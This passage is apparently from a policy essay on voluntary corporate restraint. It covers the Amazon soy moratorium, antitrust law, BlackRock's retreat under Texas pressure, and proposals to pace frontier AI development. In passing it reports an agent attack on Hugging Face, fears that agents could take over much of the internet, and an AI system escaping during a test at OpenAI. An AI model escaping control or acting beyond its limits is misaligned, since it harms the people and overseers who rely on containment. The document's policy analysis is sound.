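High coverage can itself keep leakage down. The outsiders in the example start with 20 units and must more than double in size to take on another 24. Mines and steelworks can't grow that much in a year, though a software company with access to enough computers might.

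### Bottlenecks and replacements

A harmful activity can involve thousands of actors but depend on a few companies. Thousands of farms may sell to a handful of traders or buy their drugs from a handful of manufacturers. Pressing those companies changes what everyone else can do, as the FDA's changes to drug labels did.

The bottleneck has to be hard to get around. Dozens of insurers refused to cover the Carmichael coal mine, but that didn't stop it because it didn't need that many. The effect of an agreement depends on how much business the companies outside it could take on, and how quickly.

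If the covered firms supply less of something people still want, its price rises and outsiders have more reason to produce it. This leakage should be lower if the covered firms can satisfy the same customers in a less harmful way. That helps explain the success of the Amazon soy moratorium, one of the best-studied voluntary agreements.

### How soy traders stopped buying from cleared forest

In the early 2000s, soy was spreading into the Brazilian Amazon, and annual forest loss topped 27,000 square kilometres in 2003–04, according to Mongabay's *Amazon soy moratorium defeating deforestation or greenwash diversion* (2017). On May Day 2004, protesters gathered in Santarém at a new grain terminal owned by Cargill, the largest American grain trader.

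Two years later Greenpeace published *Eating up the Amazon*, which linked chicken eaten in Europe to soy from the rainforest and named the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM. The consumer brands that Greenpeace had targeted then demanded action from the traders (Rausch, 2021, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*). In July 2006, two months after the report, two Brazilian trade associations announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly cleared Amazon land for two years. Those members handled 90% of the trade in Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020).

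The associations kept renewing the ban and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. It first applied to land cleared after July 2006, but they later moved the cutoff to July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code.

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies checked compliance. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It examined clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which contained 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season. It used a government register of rural properties to help identify who was responsible for each field. The group then listed the farms that had broken the rule, and traders had to stop buying from them. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to the Associated Press'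 *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026).

### How much forest the moratorium saved

Farmers rarely broke the rule. The working group found 64,316 hectares of soy in violation, about 1.4% of all the soy in the Amazon. But the low violation rate doesn't show how much forest the moratorium saved, because deforestation was already falling before 2006 and the government was tightening enforcement at the same time.

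Heilmayr and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the Amazon with the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna where farmers also grow soy but the moratorium didn't apply. On land suitable for soy, the annual deforestation rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. Other differences between the regions might have contributed to this gap, so the researchers also compared land unsuitable for soy. They finally estimated that the moratorium lowered the annual rate by 0.66 percentage points, give or take 0.32.

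That means deforestation was about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, which saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way. The moratorium still accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy-suitable land between 2002 and 2016.

In the state of Mato Grosso, Heilmayr and colleagues could also test what made the ban work.

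| Land in Mato Grosso | Change in the annual deforestation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under the moratorium, neither monitored nor registered | No clear change |
| Under the moratorium and monitored by the working group | −1.14 |
| Under the moratorium and on the property register | −1.15 |
| Under the moratorium, monitored and registered | −1.53 |
| Registered, but outside the moratorium | No clear change |

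The traders' threat to stop buying had no measurable effect where nobody could connect a clearing to a farm, and neither did the government's register where traders weren't refusing soy. Greenpeace was right to press companies, but the companies succeeded by using satellites and records that the state had paid for.

### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Soy farmers could have cleared land in the Cerrado instead, used gaps in the rules, or bought pasture from ranchers, who might then have cleared forest for their cattle. The UCSB Current's *Success in the Amazon*, from Heilmayr's university, reports that the moratorium didn't appear to push deforestation into other regions or sectors. The university's Bren School notes little evidence of a shift to the Cerrado but a continuing concern about it. Rausch reports that researchers disagree on this point.

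Leakage into the Cerrado would offset some of the forest saved. It would also inflate the estimate by making the Amazon look better in comparison. If the 18,000 figure were right and leakage were 60%, as in the opening example, the net saving would be 7,200 square kilometres.

The true figure is probably much better than that, because the traders didn't have to sell less soy. Farmers could plant on old pasture, and Amazon production rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, so buyers had little reason to look for another supplier. The effect on ranching is harder to trace, so supporters of the moratorium should worry most about that leak.

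### How the agreement fell apart

Farmers complained that the moratorium was stricter than the law. The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land but lets them clear the rest. The traders refused soy grown on any recently cleared land, even if the clearing was legal.

The Mato Grosso soy growers' association and committees of Brazil's Congress complained to CADE, the country's competition authority, that the traders were running a collective boycott. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against the trade associations and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day, according to the law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). A federal court blocked the order within days. According to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*, CADE decided in late September to suspend the agreement from 1 January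 2026. In November a Supreme Court judge froze all the proceedings.

The competition case had not yet led Abiove, the association that represents the largest traders, to withdraw from the agreement, but a state tax law did. Mato Grosso, Brazil's top soy-producing state, had decided to deny tax incentives to companies in private agreements that went beyond federal environmental law. The measure took effect on 1 January 2026, and Abiove said on 5 January that it was withdrawing. The head of the growers' association told the Associated Press, citing state estimates, that the incentives were worth about 4 billion reais (744 million dollars) a year.

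Tesco, Aldi, Lidl and other European supermarkets tried to preserve the rule. They wrote to the heads of the five biggest traders, saying they would still refuse soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008 and would assess each trader separately, according to Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória*. But China buys more Brazilian soy than any other country, so a trader can lose some European customers and still sell its soy.

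In August 2026 the Supreme Court found the moratorium constitutional. It also upheld the state laws that had made membership expensive (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). CADE dropped its case in September and closed it for good on 7 October, without deciding whether the agreement had broken competition law. Traders can therefore agree to the same ban again, but Mato Grosso can still make membership expensive.

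Sá Pessoa cites a study in *Science* which estimates that the end of the moratorium could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares (14,000 square kilometres) of deforestation over the next decade. That upper figure is more than three-quarters of the area Heilmayr and colleagues think the moratorium saved in its first ten years.

### Why competition law dislikes joint restraint

Competition authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to buy or sell less, because cartels do the same to control prices. According to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, CADE's complaint was that competing firms had jointly set conditions for buying soy. When 90% of buyers act together, a farmer has almost nowhere else to sell. The moratorium also worked because it covered so many buyers, so an agreement broad enough to reduce a harm is likely to attract a competition lawyer's attention.

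In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the two tests that courts use. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. A court might treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as illegal per se.

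Developers that coordinate for the sake of safety might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. Holland & Knight think developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. The pauses of summer 2026 avoided the problem because each company decided alone.

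Existing antitrust exemptions offer limited help. A federal law on joint research gives partial protection, but the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. One group had suggested a safe harbour for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That could help a few small firms share a laboratory, but an agreement to slow frontier AI would have to cover far more of the market to be worth signing.

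Congress could pass a broader exemption, or officials could supervise the talks. Either would make it safer for willing companies to cooperate, but a company could still refuse to join, or join and later leave. The worry about cartels also has some basis, because companies that agree to delay their next models have less reason to cut the price of their current ones. A sensible exemption would cover agreements on tests and training limits, but not on prices or customers.

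### Who is outside an AI agreement

A few companies train the most capable AI models. In September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated the frontier. An agreement between them might cover most of the work on the most capable models.

A halt to frontier training would address much less of a slow risk such as humanity's gradual loss of influence. Many of the employers, governments and armies that use AI could manage with a model slightly behind the best, so they could go on adopting AI for years after frontier training stopped.

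Many would also have a free alternative. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back once people have copies. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeats the figure and argues that leading companies want regulation partly to stop the gap from closing. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which answer to a government that an American agreement wouldn't bind.

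Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and the followers continue at full speed. If the leaders stop completely, the followers catch up in four months. If the leaders continue at half speed, the followers catch up in eight months, during which the leaders make four months' worth of progress. In both cases, the leaders gain four extra months for safety work before losing their lead. Slowing down less sharply spreads those months over a longer period but doesn't change the total.

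The gain grows if the followers slow down too:

months until they catch up = lead ÷ (followers' speed − leaders' speed)

If the leaders move at half speed and the followers at three-quarters speed, catching up takes 4 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 16 months, and the leaders gain eight months. The followers might well slow down if they rely on the leaders' published ideas or train on their models' answers. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that slowing American laboratories could also slow open models elsewhere and so preserve the American lead. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and much depends on whether it is true.

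### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could get out of control. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

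Amodei didn't want to halt AI training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
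3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators access. This access doesn't slow anything down, but it would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei considers it the key to any later agreement. An agreement between companies could limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

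His rivals were surprisingly friendly. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. A day later he added that companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a law (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities might reduce misuse, but it would not prevent a system from escaping during a test, as happened at OpenAI.

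Mark Zuckerberg was less keen on an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied it wasn't necessary and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns. Meta publishes open-weight models, so any agreement without it would have a large gap.

The request for antitrust relief met more resistance. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

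### What has followed

The evaluators have made the most progress. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, recommended similar steps. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture a billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. With that much money at stake, Accenture may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic.

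The United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but the companies have not announced a joint limit on how fast they develop AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The government could block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei's September essay had already called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down, since it would also cover those unwilling to do so.

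Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but it delays only one company and uses up more than a third of a four-month lead.

### Whether joint restraint needs governments

A joint slowdown faces the ten-firm problem. Companies can sometimes cooperate despite it, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can later punish any that cheat. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), an unreviewed working paper, points out that this requires patience and a clear view of what the others are doing, and argues that AI developers have neither.

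The soy traders could spot cleared fields in satellite images, but AI training is harder to detect. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem for AI, but only in companies that let them in.

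Evaluators also need enforcement to back them up. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a promise can publish the finding, but the company then decides what to do.

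The hardest problem to answer is that these companies can't control outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic can't make an unwilling Chinese developer join an agreement, or recall an open model. Even if both companies fully kept an agreement, the risk could still come from outside it, and only governments can negotiate with China or restrict its supply of chips.

Altman's reply that companies can start now is still a good one, though limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the safety rules people are actually proposing would slow progress by perhaps 1–2%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. A developer could slow down by 2% for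 a year without a treaty, which would shorten a four-month lead by about a week.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks this would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models. A four-month lead can't provide that much time unless the followers slow down too. His plan for keeping the lead relies on tighter controls on chip exports, and Anthropic partly credits existing controls for America's advantage in computing power. The time companies could use for voluntary restraint therefore comes partly from government policy. Once followers catch up, employers and armies can adopt the followers' models, however carefully the original leaders behave.

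## When politics undoes what companies have agreed

Political pressure can lead companies to abandon restraint they would otherwise have maintained. The soy traders left the Amazon moratorium because the state of Mato Grosso had made membership expensive. Vandenbergh and Gilligan favor private climate action partly because it doesn't need a majority in Congress, but politicians who oppose the goal can still act against the companies that pursue it.

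The Harvard law professor Mark Roe (2025), in *Shareholder-Driven CSR Tries to Outmaneuver the Polity*, argues that this is likely to happen whenever private action gets far ahead of the law. CSR stands for corporate social responsibility, by which he means conduct that serves society and may not be profitable. His argument has five steps:

1. Activists press companies because they think the government is too broken to act.
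2. The government could require most of what they want directly, for example by taxing carbon emissions.
3. It may have failed to do so because it can't act, because interest groups block it, or because most voters are opposed.
4. Interest groups or voters who stopped a law can also turn on companies, once private action succeeds or becomes visible.
5. Companies answer to the same legislatures and prosecutors as everyone else, so private action can't stay far from what politics would have produced.

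### Three kinds of broken government

Campaigners tend to describe all three conditions in the third step as gridlock, but Roe expects companies to fare very differently under them.

| Why there is no law | Roe's example | Likely response to visible company action |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions cannot act | The House of Representatives went nearly a month without a Speaker in 2023 | None |
| Interest groups block what most people want | Oil companies fight a carbon tax | The same groups try to undo it |
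| Most voters are opposed | Drivers reject higher fuel taxes | Politicians gain support by attacking it |

It can be hard to tell which condition applies. Most Americans say they support action on climate change, which suggests that interest groups are the obstacle. But the expanded version of Roe's paper, *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026), cites evidence that support falls quickly once a policy would cost people money. By one estimate, the average American family would be willing to pay at most a hundredth of what carbon emissions cost society. Two-thirds of Americans opposed adding 25 cents a gallon to the fuel tax, even if the money were used to lower income tax, so ordinary drivers were on the same side as the oil industry.

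### When gridlock protects companies

Roe's fourth step is too quick, because people who can block a law can't necessarily pass one. In the earlier example of veto players, the scale ran from 0 (no limits on a practice) to 10 (a total ban), and the law was at 3. Suppose the veto players have ideal levels of 2, 5, 7 and 9. The player at 2 blocks any tightening. If companies then move to 6 voluntarily, the player at 2 would like a law that forces them back, but the players at 7 and 9 would use the same veto power to block it, so the companies could stay at 6.

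Opponents can get around this by acting elsewhere. They might control a state where everyone with a veto has a position near 2, or find a prosecutor who can sue without asking a legislature. Private action is therefore most exposed where many separate authorities can each punish a company, as in the United States.

Roe accepts that an inactive government might leave private change alone, but he says inactivity hasn't protected shareholder campaigns so far. In May 2022 Republican senators proposed a bill to make large index funds hand their votes back to their investors. Congress never passed it. Roe says that Congress may have been unable to act, or that the threat alone may have been enough to make the funds back down. Both readings are plausible, but a theory that fits either is hard to test.

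### BlackRock and Texas

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, manages more than 10 trillion dollars, much of it in index funds that own a small part of almost every large listed company. Such an investor bears some of the harm that one company does to the others. In the ten-firm example, a firm that stops alone gives up 5 and spares itself only 1 in harm. But it spares the ten firms 10 in total, so an investor who owned all ten would gain 5. BlackRock and its two main rivals, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a fifth of the votes at most American public companies. They seemed to have the motive and the power to solve a problem that no single company could.

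For a few years BlackRock pressed companies to act on environmental and social problems. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to other chief executives in 2019 that society was turning to companies because governments had failed to provide lasting solutions. In the year to June 2021, the firm voted for over 40% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues.

Texas led the reaction. In August 2022 it put BlackRock on a list of financial firms that it accused of boycotting energy companies, and state funds had to sell their holdings in the listed firms. That December, state senators questioned executives from BlackRock and State Street but excused Vanguard, which had just left a climate alliance. By 2023 twenty states barred their public pension funds from investing on environmental or social grounds, while eight had rules that favoured it. In 2024 Texas and several other states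 sued all three asset managers, alleging that they had bought shares in coal companies and then pushed those companies to produce less.

BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals almost disappeared over the same period. The table shows its record, as reported by ESG Dive (2025), alongside the typical support such proposals received from all shareholders at American companies. The figures for all shareholders come from InvestmentNews' *BlackRock backs fewer proposals on climate, social issues* and BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026).

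| Year to June | Proposals BlackRock backed | Median share of votes in favour, US companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 40% | – |
| 2022 | 21% | 25% |
| 2023 | 7% | 15% |
| 2024 | 4% | 13% |
| 2025 | under 2% | 10% |

BlackRock backed 3 of 352 such proposals in calendar year 2025, according to *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (Morrison, 2026). Fink's letters changed too, and in 2023 he wrote that governments should make policy and that it wasn't for asset managers "to be the environmental police". In January 2025 BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a group committed to cutting emissions, and cited the legal scrutiny it faced. Texas took the firm off its list that June.

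A federal judge struck down the Texas law in February 2026, and the state appealed. The same month, Vanguard settled the coal case for 29.5 million dollars and agreed not to press companies to reduce their emissions. Opponents can evidently get what they want from a law that is struck down, if the companies give in before the ruling.

### Other explanations for BlackRock's retreat

The timing doesn't fit Texas's campaign perfectly, because BlackRock's support had already fallen by about half in the year to June 2022, before the state put the company on the list. Texas had passed the law behind the list in 2021, so managers had some warning. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also pushed up energy prices. Energy shares rose by more than half that year, while the American market as a whole fell by about a fifth. An investor that had pressed oil companies to shrink would have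 had to justify that to its clients.

The proposals also changed. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, widened the range of proposals that shareholders could put to a vote, and their number grew. BlackRock says many of the later ones were poor. It said that 249 of those it rejected in the year to June 2025 dealt with risks the company was already managing, 112 were too prescriptive and 33 lacked economic merit, with some failing on more than one ground.

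Roe doubts that this explains much, because support among shareholders in general only halved while BlackRock's fell by nine-tenths. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because BlackRock either backs a proposal or doesn't, so a small change in quality can greatly change the share it backs. Suppose an investor rates proposals out of 10 and backs those that score at least 7. If 45% score exactly 7 and the rest score less, making each proposal one point worse cuts the investor's support from 45% to zero.

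Some of the new proposals came from conservatives who wanted companies to do less about climate change or diversity. *2025 Global Voting Spotlight*, a summary by BlackRock executives (Abdel Majeid, Roe and Balic, 2025), reports that BlackRock backed none of the 69 such proposals it voted on in the year to June 2025. Excluding those, it supported only 7 of 289 proposals, or 2.4%, so the conservative proposals don't explain the decline in its support. Its votes do show that BlackRock withdrew from the debate without backing the conservative proposals.

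Lost business can't have been the main reason either. Investors had pulled $13.3 billion from BlackRock by March 2024, little more than a thousandth of the money it manages. Meanwhile, New York City's comptroller, who oversees public pension money, was pressing it to do more about the climate. The lawsuits and hostile publicity probably worried managers more.

Pressure from Texas and its allies probably explains most of what BlackRock said about climate change and its departure from the net-zero group, since poor shareholder proposals wouldn't explain either. BlackRock's support for shareholder proposals fell for several reasons, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

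The campaign has since lost momentum beyond BlackRock. Shareholders filed 32% fewer environmental and social proposals in 2026. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026), which gives that figure, attributes the drop to political pressure and fading interest among large investors. Some clients still want their money used this way, and BlackRock votes about 2% of its clients' shares under guidelines written for funds with climate goals.

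### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within about a month, between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Canadian banks followed, and then some of the largest British ones. In August 2025 the alliance's leaders asked the remaining members whether to end the membership system and only publish guidance. They voted to do so, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

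The American banks left the alliance just after Donald Trump won the presidential election, so a simple explanation based on elections fits their case better than BlackRock's. Roe rejects that explanation for shareholder campaigns, which grew during Trump's first term and shrank under President Biden. The banks had stayed through more than two years of attacks on BlackRock, and left only when hostile politicians were about to take over the federal government as well.

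Legal risk could instead explain why the alliance ended. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Rival banks that agree on whom to finance are more exposed to this charge than a bank acting alone. But the legal risk was partly political, because the alliance had existed for more than three years under much the same antitrust law before the election changed who would enforce it.

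Banks also had commercial reasons to leave. Interest rates had risen sharply since 2021, which hurt wind and solar projects because most of their costs come at the start. Oil and gas companies remained profitable borrowers.

Domestic politics explains less about why the Canadian and British banks left, since they faced much less hostility over the climate at home. But they do business in the United States and could become targets there. The alliance was also worth less to them without the Americans, because a bank that turns down an oil company achieves little if a larger bank in New York makes the loan instead. Opponents in one large market could therefore break up an international agreement without persuading anyone elsewhere.

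Some of the alliance's work outlasted it. According to UNEP FI, the United Nations body that hosted it, almost 150 banks had used the alliance's resources to set more than 500 targets for particular industries. Banks can keep these targets without belonging to an alliance, but they can also weaken them with less embarrassment now that no group expects them to meet a common standard.

### How private action might get further than the law

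Roe considers several ways his argument could be wrong. One is that boards, states and courts may decide differently from Congress. A conservative legislature that would never pass a climate law might still leave companies free to act on their own. Private action should also do better when nobody loses enough to organise against it. Roe suggests toxic emissions and the number of women on boards as possible examples, though BlackRock's stance on diversity also drew many attacks.

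The American chicken industry's experience supports his argument. Producers almost entirely stopped injecting antibiotics into eggs, although the federal rules of 2017 didn't require it, and no state tried to make them start again. The companies later loosened some of their antibiotics pledges, but because of supply and cost. Ending the use of a cheap drug in hatcheries threatens hardly anyone, unlike a carbon target, which threatens one of the country's most powerful industries.

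Campaigns can also shift public opinion even when they lose. The American civil rights movement suffered many defeats before it won its main laws, and small victories can keep supporters motivated until politics changes. Roe accepts this but sees little sign of it in shareholder campaigns. BlackRock's support made those campaigns look stronger than they were and united their opponents. Small victories can also persuade sympathetic politicians that companies have the problem under control.

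He suggests that activists might have done better to seek modest changes quietly. That would be difficult for most campaigns. Greenpeace beat Shell over the Brent Spar because millions of people were watching, and a company has much less reason to give in to a campaign nobody has heard of. Quiet methods suit investors and staff, who can raise concerns privately.

Roe's most practical suggestion is that activists might have done better to join forces with executives instead of large shareholders, because American executives have usually beaten shareholders in fights over legislation. Executives want protection from investors who care only about profit, and activists could offer to support that in exchange for firm commitments. But in the 1980s many states let managers resist takeovers in order to protect employees, and the managers did little for employees afterwards. Roe also doubts that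 such a bargain would be good for the country.

A company that has already accepted a costly limit may also change sides politically and want the law to impose the same limit on its competitors. And as more people drive electric cars, fewer voters will object to a fuel tax. But Roe points out that by the time there is enough political support to protect private action, there may also be enough to pass a law, which would do more.

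### Laws can be undone too

Opponents can undo laws too. Australia began charging its largest emitters for carbon dioxide in July 2012. The opposition campaigned against the "carbon tax", won the election of September 2013 and repealed the tax in July 2014. It had lasted two years, less time than the American banks stayed in their alliance.

But repeal took longer than a company's retreat. The new Australian government had campaigned on repeal and still needed ten months to achieve it, because the Senate voted it down until new members took their seats. The banks could retreat without an election or a vote by anyone outside the company. Veto players make a law hard to pass, but they also make it hard to repeal as long as some of them still support it.

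A regulator's rules are easier to reverse than a statute. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to report the risks that climate change posed to them. Opponents, including 25 state attorneys general, challenged the rule in court, and a year later, under a new president, the agency stopped defending it. Pressing the government therefore protects best against reversal when it produces a statute, which is also the hardest result to get.

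### Why Washington has not regulated frontier AI

By the autumn of 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting how companies develop frontier AI. Gridlock only partly explains this, because Congress can legislate on AI when few people object. In 2025 it passed a law requiring online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. The House vote was 409 to 2.

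Public opposition explains even less. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. A Pew survey the same year found that 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Roe's evidence on carbon is a reason for caution, because slower development is a vague drawback and support might shrink if people expected to lose jobs or savings. Voters can also favor regulation without caring enough to change their vote. Still, these polls are strong evidence that most Americans don't oppose regulation.

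The fight over state AI laws is closer to the example of veto players. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July, and another attempt failed later that year. Those who wanted less regulation could block a federal law, but they couldn't get Congress to cancel the state ones. In December President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding.

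Trump has also been the clearest obstacle to federal limits. By 14 September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, the president had rejected guardrails for AI. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". He was evidently paying more attention to the risks by then, but neither the accord nor the appointment legally limited any developer.

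Blockage therefore describes the federal government's inaction better than incapacity or public opposition does. The AI industry has contributed to that blockage. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than 100 million dollars to support candidates who favour light regulation. But the industry is more divided than the oil companies were over carbon. Anthropic wants a federal law, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. If OpenAI keeps to that position, it could end up changing sides in the way Roe describes.

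### Which company limits the government might attack

If blockage is the right description, Roe's argument implies that the government will attack some of the limits AI companies set for themselves. It has already done so once, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models.

Other kinds of restraint have drawn a milder response. The developers' pauses in the summer of 2026 brought no comparable punishment, and the White House Accord endorsed outside auditors. The pauses were for security work and, unlike Anthropic's refusal, did not deny the government anything it was asking for. Opponents may also have seen no need to attack the pauses because they were so brief.

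A long joint slowdown would be a much more tempting target. It would conflict directly with what Trump has said he wants and support David Sacks's accusation that the developers want a cartel. Federal prosecutors or a hostile state attorney general could bring an antitrust case without a vote in Congress, and the developers could cancel the agreement in a day to end the case. Campaigners who want such a slowdown would therefore need at least the president's tolerance, and he is also the main obstacle to a law.

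## Whether company commitments replace laws or prepare them

A campaigner who wins a promise from a company may also make a law on the same subject more or less likely. If AI developers agree to outside audits, legislators may decide that a law is unnecessary, or they may see that audits are practical and require them.

The crowding-out hypothesis is that company action makes a law less likely or weaker, because voters, activists and officials think the companies are handling the problem and ask for less. The preparation hypothesis is that the same action makes a law more likely or stronger, because it shows that a rule is workable, gives legislators a text to copy, and gives companies that have already paid for the change a reason to want their rivals bound too.

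Whether a company's pledge replaces a law or prepares the way for one depends on what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe. A law that follows a pledge might have come sooner without it. The same pledge can also do both, if it makes an undemanding law more likely to pass and a demanding one less likely.

### A promise that satisfies a veto player

In the earlier example of veto players, current law was at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and players with ideal levels of 5, 7 and 9 could agree on any limit up to 7. If the companies voluntarily move to 5, the player whose ideal is 5 will be satisfied and will block anything stricter. By moving two points, the companies avoid a law that could have required them to move four.

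The economist David Baron reached a similar result in a 2014 model. As Egorov and Harstad summarise it, the firm meets the government's demands up to the point where any attempt at further regulation would end in gridlock. In their own model, officials may hold back even when nobody can veto a rule, because they hope the firm will act on its own and make the rule unnecessary.

But the player at 5 should still accept a law at 5, since the companies might break their promise. The voluntary move has therefore blocked the laws between 5 and 7 but made a law at 5 fairly easy to pass.

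### Giving a company a reason to want the law

In Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant's 2013 model, pressure on one company could lead to a law for all companies. As Egorov and Harstad describe it, activists force individual firms to regulate themselves in order to change how those firms lobby later. A firm forced to cut its emissions wants its competitors to do the same, so it supports public regulation it would otherwise have opposed.

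Suppose a firm bears none of the harm from a practice and saves 5 by continuing it, so it lobbies against a law that would ban the practice. Activists then force this firm alone to stop. It loses the 5, plus another 2 when cheaper rivals take some of its customers. A law would now cost it nothing more and would win back the 2, so it has a reason to lobby for one.

This only works if the firm can't easily reverse its reform. If it could quietly do so, it would regain all 7, which is worth far more to it than the law. So farmers who have already removed their cages are better allies than a company that has only announced a change. The firm may also oppose the law if customers pay extra for its cleaner product, because it would lose that premium once every rival had to match it.

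### Experiments on crowding out

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about companies that had agreed to milder measures, and answered again.

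The milder step varied in two ways. In the packaging example from Malhotra (2019), companies would use either 70% or 30% recycled plastic in their containers, and either all or half of the companies would take part.

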